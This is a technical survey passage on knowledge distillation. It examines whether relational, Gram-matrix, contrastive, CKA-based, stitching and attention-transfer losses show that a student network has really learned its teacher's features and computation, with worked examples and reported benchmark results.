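Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, took their idea from structural linguistics, which holds that a sign has no meaning apart from its relations to other signs. They treat the features of an image in the same way. Let $t_i$ and $s_i$ be the teacher's and the student's features for example $i$. The first of their two losses compares distances, each divided by the average distance $\mu$ in the batch:

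$$\psi_D(t_i,t_j) = \frac{\|t_i - t_j\|}{\mu_t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{i \neq j} \ell\big(\psi_D(t_i,t_j),\, \psi_D(s_i,s_j)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small difference and in proportion to a large one. The second loss compares, in the same way, the angle at the middle example of every triplet:

$$\psi_A(t_i,t_j,t_k) = \cos \angle\, t_i t_j t_k = \left\langle \frac{t_i - t_j}{\|t_i - t_j\|},\, \frac{t_k - t_j}{\|t_k - t_j\|} \right\rangle$$

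If the distance loss is zero, the student's features on that batch must have the form

$$s_i = c\,R\,t_i + v$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $R$ is a rotation or reflection and $v$ is a fixed shift. The student may turn, mirror, move and resize the whole arrangement, but it may not bend it or stretch it in one direction.

Park and colleagues suggest that matching angles gives the student more flexibility than matching distances, which may be true during training but not at a loss of zero. At that point, every triangle formed by the student's features has the same angles as the teacher's corresponding triangle, so the two are similar. Triangles that share a side must have the same scale factor, so one factor applies to the whole batch and the normalised distances match as well. The only exception is a batch whose features all lie on one line.

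Relational losses therefore penalize some faults that a learned projector can hide. In the earlier XOR example, the teacher's hidden state was a pair of bits $(a, b)$, and the student added a shortcut $s$ that the projector discarded. The teacher's four training points form a square. With the shortcut, the student's four points are $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. These are all $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so they form a regular tetrahedron, and the distance loss is above zero. But a shortcut stored at a small enough scale barely raises the loss, as with an orthogonal projector.

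### Inner products, and a batch of three

Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, compare inner products instead. They flatten the activations of a layer into one row per image, which gives a matrix $Q$, and form the table of inner products between all pairs of images, called a Gram matrix. Then they scale each row of the table to length 1:

$$\tilde{G} = QQ^{\top}, \qquad G_{[i,:]} = \frac{\tilde{G}_{[i,:]}}{\|\tilde{G}_{[i,:]}\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{SP} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\|G_t - G_s\|_F^2$$

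where $b$ is the number of images in the batch. Linear CKA compares the same kind of table after centring the features, although networks can raise CKA cheaply when it becomes a training target.

A batch of three images shows what equal Gram matrices do not determine. Suppose the teacher's layer has one neuron for wheels and one for wings.

| Image | Teacher's features | Student's features |
|---|---|---|
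| Bicycle | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Bird | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Aeroplane | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

No student neuron stands for wheels or for wings. But the inner product of bicycle and bird is $5 \times 0 + 0 \times 5 = 0$ in the teacher and $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$ in the student. For bicycle and aeroplane it is 25 in the teacher, and $-3 + 28 = 25$ in the student. The other entries agree too, and both networks have the table

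$$\tilde{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 & 25 \\ 0 & 25 & 25 \\ 25 & 25 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The student's features are the teacher's, rotated by about 53 degrees. Equal Gram matrices always imply a relation of this kind. The squared length of any weighted sum of the teacher's vectors, $\sum_i a_i t_i$, is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, t_i^{\top} t_j$, which depends only on the weights and the Gram matrix. The same weighted sum of the student's vectors therefore has the same length. This means that the linear map taking each $t_i$ to $s_i$ preserves all lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection, possibly into a space of different width.

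Scaling the rows gives the student a little more freedom, because a zero loss now only requires each row of its table to be the teacher's row times a positive number $d_i$. Both tables are symmetric, so $d_i = d_j$ whenever images $i$ and $j$ have a non-zero inner product. The bicycle and the bird have an inner product of zero, but each has a non-zero one with the aeroplane, so all three must share one scale. If a batch split into groups with zero inner products between them, each group could have its own scale. Unlike the distance loss, this loss does not allow a shift, because adding the same vector to every example changes the inner products.

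### Rotation and the layers above

A perfect relational score establishes the first of the four steps, that the student's layer carries the teacher's features, about as well as an orthogonal projector does. The rotation does no harm, because the next layer's weights can undo it. In the batch above, the teacher reads out the wing feature with the weights $(0, 1)$, and the student can do so with $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both get 0 for the bicycle and 5 for the bird and the aeroplane. Different weights can also compensate for a change of scale, and different biases can compensate for a shift. An analyst who has identified the teacher's wing neuron must look for a direction in the student's layer instead of a neuron, but the causal steps can be the same.

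For convolutional layers, Tung and Mori flatten channels and image positions into one long vector, so their loss also permits rotations that mix different positions. The networks they used average over positions before the classifier, and no choice of classifier weights can undo such a mix after that averaging, so the classification loss has to rule it out.

The loss leaves the later layers themselves entirely free, and this freedom is not harmless. Suppose that the task is to decide whether the object in the image can fly, and that the teacher simply outputs the wing feature $b$. A student could recover both $a$ (wheels) and $b$ from its rotated features and then output

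$$5 - \max(0,\, a - b)$$

For the bicycle, bird and aeroplane, the student outputs 0, 5 and 5, the same as the teacher. For a stone, which has neither wheels nor wings, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 5. The student has learned to treat everything as flying unless it has more wheels than wings. Its relational loss is zero, and would still be zero if its last layer were random.

Park and colleagues advise against using their losses alone where individual output values matter, as in a classifier's final layer, because the losses do not transfer those values. By contrast, *Quantum Relational Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that minimising relational losses also aligns the outputs of student and teacher, even without direct supervision. The argument assumes that the outputs differ by at most a constant times the difference between the features. But a rotation can make the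 features differ a great deal while the relational loss stays at zero. If the student in the three-image batch kept the teacher's weights for wings, $(0, 1)$, it would give the bicycle a wing score of 4 and the bird a score of 3. Something else, usually a loss on the outputs, has to fit the later layers to the rotated features.

None of this addresses the third step, computing the features in the same way. Matching relations at several depths would constrain the earlier layers more, but Tung and Mori found that adding the ends of earlier blocks did not improve accuracy, and they used only the last convolutional layer in the rest of their experiments. They suggest that similarities in earlier layers are less informative because those layers encode generic features present in many images.

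### Telling matched pairs from unmatched ones

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, make comparisons across the two networks. Their method, CRD, uses the penultimate layers. It takes a pair consisting of one teacher vector $t$ and one student vector $s$, which may come from the same image (a matched pair) or from two different images. A small learned function $h(t, s)$, called the critic, estimates the probability that the pair is matched. For every matched pair the critic also gets $N$ unmatched ones, and training adjusts both the critic and the student to maximise

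$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log h(t,s)\big] + N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unmatched}}\big[\log\big(1 - h(t,s)\big)\big]$$

The student therefore learns features that make the critic's job easy.

The justification comes from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By Bayes' rule, the best possible critic is

$$h^*(t,s) = \frac{p(t,s)}{p(t,s) + N\,p(t)\,p(s)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log h^*(t,s) \le -\log N + \log\frac{p(t,s)}{p(t)\,p(s)}$$

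Averaged over matched pairs, the last term is the mutual information $I(T;S)$ between the teacher's features and the student's. Rearranging gives $I(T;S) \ge \log N + \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[\log h^*]$. The term for unmatched pairs is never positive, so adding it keeps the inequality true, and a worse critic only loosens it:

$$I(T;S) \ge \log N + \mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}$$

Raising the objective thus raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the teacher's and student's features. But mutual information does not depend on geometry, because any invertible re-encoding of the student's features leaves it unchanged. A student that stored the teacher's features in encrypted form would have as much mutual information with the teacher as an exact copy would.

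On a fixed training set, maximizing mutual information constrains the student even less. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. Suppose that each network gives every image a different vector, as even an untrained network usually does. The student's vector then identifies the image, which determines the teacher's vector, so the mutual information is already at its maximum of $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. Any pressure on the student to resemble the teacher has to come from the limited form of the critic.

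That form is

$$h(t,s) = \frac{e^{\,g_t(t)\cdot g_s(s)/\tau}}{e^{\,g_t(t)\cdot g_s(s)/\tau} + N/M}$$

where $M$ is the number of training images, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $g_t$ and $g_s$ are learned linear projections to a common width, scaled to length 1. The critic has access only to the cosine between the two projected vectors. To help it, the student must produce features that, after a linear map, point closer to the teacher's vector for the same image than to its vectors for other images. An encrypted copy would fail this test.

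This constrains geometry less than requiring equal Gram matrices. The projection $g_s$ can absorb any invertible linear map of the student's layer, including one that stretches some directions, and it can ignore some directions, where the XOR student's shortcut could again lie. If we leave out biases, each example's vector can also have any length. The projection $g_t$ is learned too, so it can discard teacher features that aren't needed to tell images apart. If the student's projected vectors pointed in exactly the same directions as the teacher's, the angles between examples would be the same in both projected spaces, but separating matched from unmatched pairs doesn't require an exact fit.

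CRD therefore partly supports the first step but leaves the second open. An exact linear match, $Wh_s = h_t$, at the layer just before the classifier would come close to fixing how the classifier uses the features. CRD matches that layer, but it uses cosines, which do not guarantee this equality. The third step also remains open here.

### What the original experiments measured

All three papers judge their losses mainly by how well the student performs its task. Tian, Krishnan and Isola compared them on CIFAR-100 with 13 pairs of networks, three of which appear here:

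| Method | ResNet32x4 to ResNet8x4 | ResNet50 to MobileNetV2 | WRN-40-2 to ShuffleNetV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 72.50% | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| Output distillation | 73.33% | 67.35% | 74.83% |
| Relational | 71.90% | 64.43% | 72.21% |
| Similarity-preserving | 72.94% | 68.08% | 74.52% |
| CRD | 75.51% | 69.11% | 76.05% |
| The teacher itself | 79.42% | 79.34% | 75.61% |

CRD beat output distillation on all 13 teacher-student pairs, the similarity-preserving loss on two, and the relational loss on none. The two losses that fix the geometry more tightly therefore did worse than CRD, which allows the most freedom of the three.

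A recent comparison has a similar result. Mugisha and Irakiza (2026), in *Representational Difference Distillation*, retrained the first pair and got 72.93% with output distillation, 71.55% with the relational loss and 75.45% with CRD. They also tried to concentrate training on the relations that the student gets wrong. For each image $i$, they rank all the others by distance in both networks, and score the disagreement about image $j$ as

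$$\text{diff}_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^{t}_{ij} - r^{s}_{ij}}{\min(r^{t}_{ij},\, r^{s}_{ij}) + 1}\right)$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\gamma = 0.1$. An image that is the student's 3rd nearest neighbour and the teacher's 300th scores almost 1, while ranks of 3,000 and 3,297 give 0.01. Their loss adapts CRD, pulling the student towards neighbours it has missed and away from those it has wrongly grouped. It reached 75.58%. They ran each method only once and regard the two as equal, so there is no sign yet that correcting the worst relational errors makes a student more accurate than ordinary CRD.

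Two of the original papers also measured resemblance to the teacher. Tung and Mori plotted their matching loss against test error for students trained with three different methods and found a correlation. This correlation may have little to do with imitation, because any accurate classifier will tend to produce a last-layer Gram matrix with high values for images of the same class and low values elsewhere, whatever steps it uses to classify them. Tung and Mori also show that trained networks of quite different sizes share this pattern.

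Tian, Krishnan and Isola looked at the outputs. Across the test images, the logits for some classes rise and fall together, and these correlations were closer to the teacher's in a CRD student than in students trained alone, by output distillation or by attention transfer. This is a summary over many images. Two networks may both tend to confuse cats with dogs, and still disagree about which cats look like dogs. A closer behavioural test is whether contrastive students inherit a teacher's reliance on planted shortcuts, which Wu, Lubana and colleagues examined in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*

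Tian, Krishnan and Isola found that methods that match intermediate layers did badly when the teacher and student had different styles of architecture. With MobileNetV2 as the student, FitNets and attention transfer were worse than no distillation. They suggest that each style of architecture has its own path from input to output, and that forcing the student to imitate the teacher's intermediate features may conflict with it. If so, matching late layers works better partly because it lets the student process the input differently from the teacher.

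### Students that outperform their teachers

Some of the best results in these papers are evidence against a close match between student and teacher on new inputs. Park and colleagues trained students with relational losses alone, without labels, for image retrieval, where the network has to place images of the same category near each other. On Cars 196, a dataset of car photographs, the nearest neighbour of a test image belonged to the right category 77.17% of the time with the teacher and 82.50% with a smaller student.

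If the student had copied the teacher's relative distances, it would have found the same nearest neighbours and scored the same. The two networks must therefore disagree about the nearest neighbour for at least 5% of the test images. The student's smaller size does not explain this, because a student with the teacher's own architecture scored 85.65%. Feature length does not explain it either. The teacher's features all have length 1 and these students' features do not, but the smaller student still reached 80.00% when its features were also restricted to length 1.

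CRD students differ from their teachers in a similar way. Tian, Krishnan and Isola froze the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear classifier on them using another dataset, STL-10. The classifier reached 68.6% accuracy with the teacher's features, 69.7% with those of a student trained alone, and 71.6% with those of a CRD student. If the CRD student's features had been a rotated copy of the teacher's, the classifier should have done about equally well with both.

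The student can also do worse than its teacher. Park and colleagues trained a student on Cars 196 and tested it on birds, dogs and the everyday objects of CIFAR-100. It found the right category much less often than it did on cars, while the teacher did about as well on these images as the pretrained network it started from. Park and colleagues conclude that the relational loss adapts a student strongly to its training domain at the expense of others. For the fourth step, this means that even the geometry, which the loss targets directly, can fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

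## Similarity scores as training targets

Researchers designed CKA to compare trained networks. It is also differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the score, so it can be used in a training loss. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) uses it to make the members of an ensemble less alike, and a recent method called circuit distillation uses it to make chosen parts of a student more like the teacher's. However, a high score is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when a network was trained to increase that score.

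### Scores that nobody trained for

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used linear CKA, a similarity score, to find the most similar layer in another. This was the layer in the same position 96% of the time for the ResNets, but only 35% of the time for ten small vision transformers.

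Those ResNets became similar because they had the same data, architecture and training method, even though nothing in their training rewarded similarity. Ordinary training also tends to favour small weights, which push the linear networks of Braun and colleagues towards the same geometry. A high score is informative in such networks because it is a by-product of learning the same task under the same pressures.

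When a similarity score is part of the loss, training can raise the score without bringing the student's computation closer to the teacher's, because gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss most easily.

A similarity score needs a baseline even when no network was trained to raise it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a normal CIFAR-10 classifier with a network trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was fairly high in both comparisons, although the filters looked completely different, probably because early layers still reflect how similar the images are to each other. DistilGPT-2 also has a high CKA with GPT-2, even though it lacks one of GPT-2's circuits.

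### The arithmetic of CKA

Each principal component of a layer assigns a number to every example. Let $u_i$ be the list of those numbers for component $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the component's variance. With $s$ for the student and $t$ for the teacher, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^{s}\,\lambda_j^{t}\,\langle u_i^{s}, u_j^{t}\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^{t})^2}}$$

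The term $\langle u_i^{s}, u_j^{t}\rangle^2$ is 1 if the two components order and space the examples identically, and 0 if they are unrelated. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), but with extra weights for variance. CCA is an older measure built from correlations between directions. The variance weights make a high CKA score easy to reach.

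Suppose that student and teacher share one direction of variance 100, which might encode the brightness of an image. Each network also has ten directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. Only the shared direction contributes to the numerator:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100 \times 100}{100^2 + 10 \times 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}010} \approx 0.999$$

Everything the task needs may lie in the ten small directions. They hold 9% of the variance, but matching none of them lowers the student's similarity score by only 0.001. Matching one would raise the score by about 0.0001, while matching the large direction would raise it 10,000 times as much. If the output loss requires the student to tell the classes apart, the student must have something useful in its small directions, but this may differ from what the teacher has in its own.

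Other measures are less lopsided. Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) resembles CKA but weights each direction by its variance instead of its square, and gives $100/110 \approx 0.909$ here. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived this difference in general. If one replaces a layer's component $k$ with noise of equal variance, the scores between the original and the altered layer are approximately

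$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

These formulas closely predicted the scores on recordings from five experiments with monkeys.

### Which scores track a change in function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether a real network keeps useful information in its low-variance directions. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They also used each similarity measure to calculate the distance between the reduced layer and the original, and compared it with the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

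The damage measured by CKA did not exceed this yardstick until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, reached its threshold with about 85% of the components removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, reached its threshold with about 55% removed, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

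PWCCA's sensitivity has a price. It put the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. A measure can fail by missing changes that matter or by reacting to ones that don't, so Ding and colleagues also tested both at once. They collected many versions of a network and picked the one that performed best on some test. Then they checked whether the versions furthest from it by each measure were also the furthest behind in performance. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely:

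| What varied | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights, deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

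No measure is best on every test, although Procrustes is always close to the best on the first three. The last three rows test the networks on unfamiliar inputs, but the similarity scores were computed on familiar ones. All three measures partly predicted which networks would behave differently on the misleading sentence pairs, where accuracy varied from 0 to nearly 60%. They did so weakly or hardly at all on the other two tests with unfamiliar inputs. None of these networks had been trained for similarity, so the table shows the scores under favourable conditions.

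### Raising the score directly

Cloos and colleagues studied the effects of optimising for the similarity score alone. They started with a table of random numbers the size of a brain recording and used gradient descent to change the numbers until their similarity to the recording was close to 1. In one of the recordings, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to report either the colour or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. During the optimisation, the researchers used a linear decoder to test whether the table showed which of the two the monkey was supposed to report.

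When CKA was the target, the decoder never did as well on the optimised table as on the real recording, even with a score near 1. Plain linear regression without cross-validation had the same problem. Both targets led the optimisation to reproduce the largest principal component first and the small ones late, whereas optimising Procrustes similarity captured small components much earlier. The threshold for a good score also varied between recordings. A Procrustes score of 0.5 (rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match) could be good for one recording, while another needed 0.8.

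Random data with the same variances produced nearly the same order of learning, so this result isn't specific to brains. However, some of the optimised tables encoded the task better than the recordings did, for reasons that remain unclear. The tables were much less constrained than any student network, which has to compute its features from an input and use them to answer.

Davari and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy. They calculated CKA between every pair of its layers, chose a different table of CKA values as a target, and retrained the network on two losses. One loss distilled the original network's outputs to preserve its answers. The other moved the CKA values towards the target, and the procedure reduced its weight if accuracy on validation data fell too far.

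| Target | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The altered values also appeared on the test set, so computing CKA on ordinary held-out images would not have exposed the manipulation.

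A plot of the last hidden layer after training for maximum similarity between all layers shows how the network did this. Part of one class had moved far away from everything else, although the training objective did not explicitly call for it.

Such a move can raise CKA because high-variance directions dominate the score. If a layer shifts 1% of the images by 100 units along a new direction, that direction has a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$. If another layer also shifts the same images by 100 units, the two layers share a direction of variance 99. Ten unrelated directions of variance 1 in each layer then hardly affect the score, which is again about 0.999. The shift doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the new direction.

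A shift in only one of two layers has the opposite effect. Davari and colleagues prove what happens to CKA between a layer and a copy of it in which some examples have moved a very long way. When half of the examples move, CKA tends to

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\,\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $x$ is an example's centred activation, $m$ is the average of $x$ over the half that stays put, and $d$ measures how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. If the difference between the two halves accounts for 5% of the variance and $d$ is 16, CKA falls to 0.2, even though every example keeps its place within its half. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, moving a whole class brought CKA close to zero, yet a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Used as a loss, CKA can therefore penalise a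 harmless difference heavily while nearly ignoring an important one.

These experiments changed the similarities between layers of one network, not between a student and a teacher. But the second loss was ordinary output distillation, and it did not prevent the manipulation. Adding an output loss to a similarity score therefore does not guarantee that a student will raise the score by learning the teacher's mechanisms.

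### Representation and function come apart

The experiments on CKA don't settle whether a better similarity score would solve the problem, but Braun and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

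Adding hidden neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero leaves a network's function exactly the same, because nothing downstream depends on them. But every similarity score includes these neurons. A student with spare capacity could use them to carry the teacher's features and compute its answers with the rest of the layer. If the idle neurons had much larger activations than the others, CKA with the teacher would be close to 1 even though the student didn't use the teacher's features.

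A learned linear projector performs linear prediction, which has a related weakness. Braun and colleagues measured how well one linear network's hidden activations predicted another's, both for pairs that computed the same function and for pairs that computed different ones. On average, the fit was only slightly better when the function was the same. The fit depended mainly on whether the first network's hidden layer had kept information about the input that its task did not require. A layer that retains much of the input can predict many other layers, whatever the network uses that layer for.

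Generalisation does not remove this freedom either, since the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues can have low error on a second dataset with almost any hidden activations. Training tends to favour small weights, which discourages idle neurons with large incoming weights, but a matching loss would reward such neurons.

### Model stitching

One alternative is to test whether another network can use the features. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable map, and freezes everything else. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method for comparing networks. To stitch the student's first $l$ layers, $S_{\le l}$, to the teacher's layers above $m$, $T_{>m}$, one looks for the map $g$ that gives the lowest error, and subtracts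 the teacher's own error:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{g}\; \text{Err}\big(T_{>m} \circ g \circ S_{\le l}\big) - \text{Err}(T)$$

The map has to be simple, usually linear, so that it can translate between the layers without learning the task. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The combined network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when they stitched at later layers.

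Stitching measures similarity by lost accuracy, so a penalty of 3 percentage points means that accuracy falls by that much when the student's lower layers replace the teacher's. The stitch can also drop useless features that would lower CKA. In experiments, networks with different starting weights had stitching penalties of up to 3%, although CKA between them was sometimes 0. For networks trained with and without labels, the penalty was at most 5%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

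Stitching a student's lower layers to its teacher's upper layers tests whether the student carries features that the teacher can use, but not whether the student uses them itself. In the earlier XOR example, the student held the teacher's bits $a$ and $b$ but answered from a shortcut $s$. A stitch from the student to the teacher would discard $s$, and the teacher's upper layers would compute XOR perfectly.

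The reverse stitch would fail because the student's upper layers require $s$, which equals $a$ XOR $b$, and no linear map can compute this from the teacher's two bits. The stitched network would get at most three of the four cases right. Stitching in both directions is therefore more informative than stitching in one, although success in both would still not show how each network computes the features.

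### When the stitch does the work

Stitching is vulnerable to the same problem as CKA because the map between the networks is trained to reduce the penalty. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues joined late layers of small ResNets to much earlier layers of other networks and found that the combination could still reach high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing different features that gave similar results, rather than reproducing those the upper network normally receives.

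Balogh and Jelasity tested this suspicion by stitching layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. They fitted the stitch in two ways. The first trains it on the task to make the combined network as accurate as possible. The second, direct matching, uses no labels and chooses the linear map that best reproduces the receiving layer's normal activations. They scored both methods by the combined network's accuracy.

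| How often the measure finds the right layer | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitch fitted by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

With the stitch trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training caused this failure, since each such stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which never made this error within a network.

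Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failure to activations unlike any that the receiving layers normally get. The trained stitch produces unusual inputs that happen to make the upper network give the right answers. To check this, they trained a detector for each layer to separate its normal activations from abnormal ones, and concluded that stitches trained on the task tend to produce abnormal ones. Even a linear map between two frozen halves of a network is flexible enough to do this.

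Direct matching avoids the problem, but it fits the same kind of map as a linear projector. For a student trained with a projector, the closeness of the fit therefore only measures the matching loss again. The accuracy of the stitched network is more useful, because the matching loss did not optimize it.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the stitching error from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, and proposes stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch itself has learned. But stitching and CKA can disagree in practice. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tested networks on inputs constructed so that the lower network represents them in the same way as ordinary test images, and found that CKA could differ considerably from the similarity that stitching indicated.

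### Cheap solutions and actual students

A defender of feature matching can accept all these results and still expect students to learn what their teachers do. The results show that a network can reach a target score without doing so, but they don't show that distillation produces such networks. The experiments were designed to find failures. One aimed for a CKA table shaped like a goblin, which has no practical use, and another used a table of free numbers, which had no task to perform. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications.

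A real student might avoid solutions that match the teacher's features without using them. A narrow student has few neurons to spare for unused features, and penalties on large weights discourage it from keeping large ones. If the teacher's features are useful for the task, learning them lowers both the output loss and the matching loss. Chen and colleagues' projector experiments fit this view, since adding a projector raised both CKA and accuracy although the loss did not contain CKA.

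But moving a cluster of examples takes only one direction, and gradient descent found that solution unprompted while a distillation loss was holding the outputs in place. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when one doesn't know or control how a network was trained. In distillation one usually does know, and what one knows is that training rewarded the score. How likely the cheap route is depends on the student's spare capacity, the weight of the matching loss, and how strongly the outputs depend on directions to which the score gives little weight. These differ from one student to the next, so a general argument cannot settle the matter. The following controls can help to decide a given case:

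- Compute the score on held-out inputs, including some of an unfamiliar kind. A score that falls sharply outside the training set reflects a fit to particular examples. One that survives on ordinary test images is weak evidence, because the manipulated CKA tables also survived there.
- Use a measure that was absent from the loss. For a student trained to raise CKA, the Procrustes distance is a good choice. When Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of measures together on one of the brain recordings, a high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but a high CKA allowed a low Procrustes similarity. Probes for properties that the task needs can reveal losses that both measures miss.
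- Compare layer pairs that the loss did not match. If the student has taken over the teacher's sequence of steps, nearby layers should become more alike too, and each student layer should most resemble the teacher layer at the corresponding stage. A rise at the matched pair alone suggests that the student has only met the loss. A rise elsewhere is not conclusive, since changes at one layer can spread to its neighbours.
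- Train a randomly matched student, with the same loss and the same number of matched layers, but with teacher layers assigned at random. If it becomes just as accurate, the benefit of matching does not depend on following the teacher's order of computation. If it also reaches equally high scores on its own matched pairs, high scores are easy to obtain and the ordinary student's score is unremarkable.
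- Intervene on the matched features. Deleting them, or replacing them with their values on another input, should change the student's output as the same intervention changes the teacher's. A student that carries the features in idle neurons would pass the comparisons of scores on that layer but fail here, because its output would not change at all. Testing how the student computes the features requires further interventions on the layers below.

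## Matching attention maps

Two different methods are called attention transfer. In a convolutional network, an attention map only summarizes the features, recording how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. In a transformer, it is the table of weights that sets how much information each token takes from every other token. Because the transformer uses these weights in its computation, a student that reproduces them might seem to have acquired part of the teacher's mechanism.

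### How strongly each position responds

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, assumed that the size of a neuron's activation indicates how important the neuron is for a given image. Let $A_c(p)$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$. The map they used most adds up the squared activations over all $C$ channels. Writing its values at all positions as a vector $m$, the student minimises

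$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j}\left\| \frac{m_s^{j}}{\|m_s^{j}\|} - \frac{m_t^{j}}{\|m_t^{j}\|}\right\|, \qquad m(p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} A_c(p)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $j$ runs over the matched pairs of layers and $\beta$ is a weight. The method needs no projector, because the sum removes the channels.

The sum also removes most of the information in the layer. Suppose a layer has one channel for wheels and one for wings, and the image has two positions.

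| | Left | Right | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (25, 25) |
| Student | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (25, 25) |

The maps are identical, so the matching loss is zero. But the teacher's layer represents a wheel on the left and a wing on the right, while the student's layer represents two wheels. A learned projector would expose the difference, since it would have to map the student's (5, 0) to both (5, 0) and (0, 5). The closest single output to both is (2.5, 2.5), which leaves half of the teacher's squared length unmatched.

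The loss can also penalise a student that has all of the teacher's features. With activations of (5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the student distinguishes the wheel from the wing as reliably as the teacher does, but its attention map is (25, 0.25), which doesn't match the teacher's. The loss, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether the student's layer carries the teacher's features.

Students still benefit from attention transfer. On CIFAR-10, a small network had an error rate of 8.77% without a teacher, 8.51% when it matched full activations as in FitNets, and 7.93% with attention transfer. Output distillation did better still with the same teacher and student, at 7.41%. Attention transfer constrains the student's features less than full matching does, and here too the looser constraint gave the more accurate student, in all four pairs of networks that Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried.

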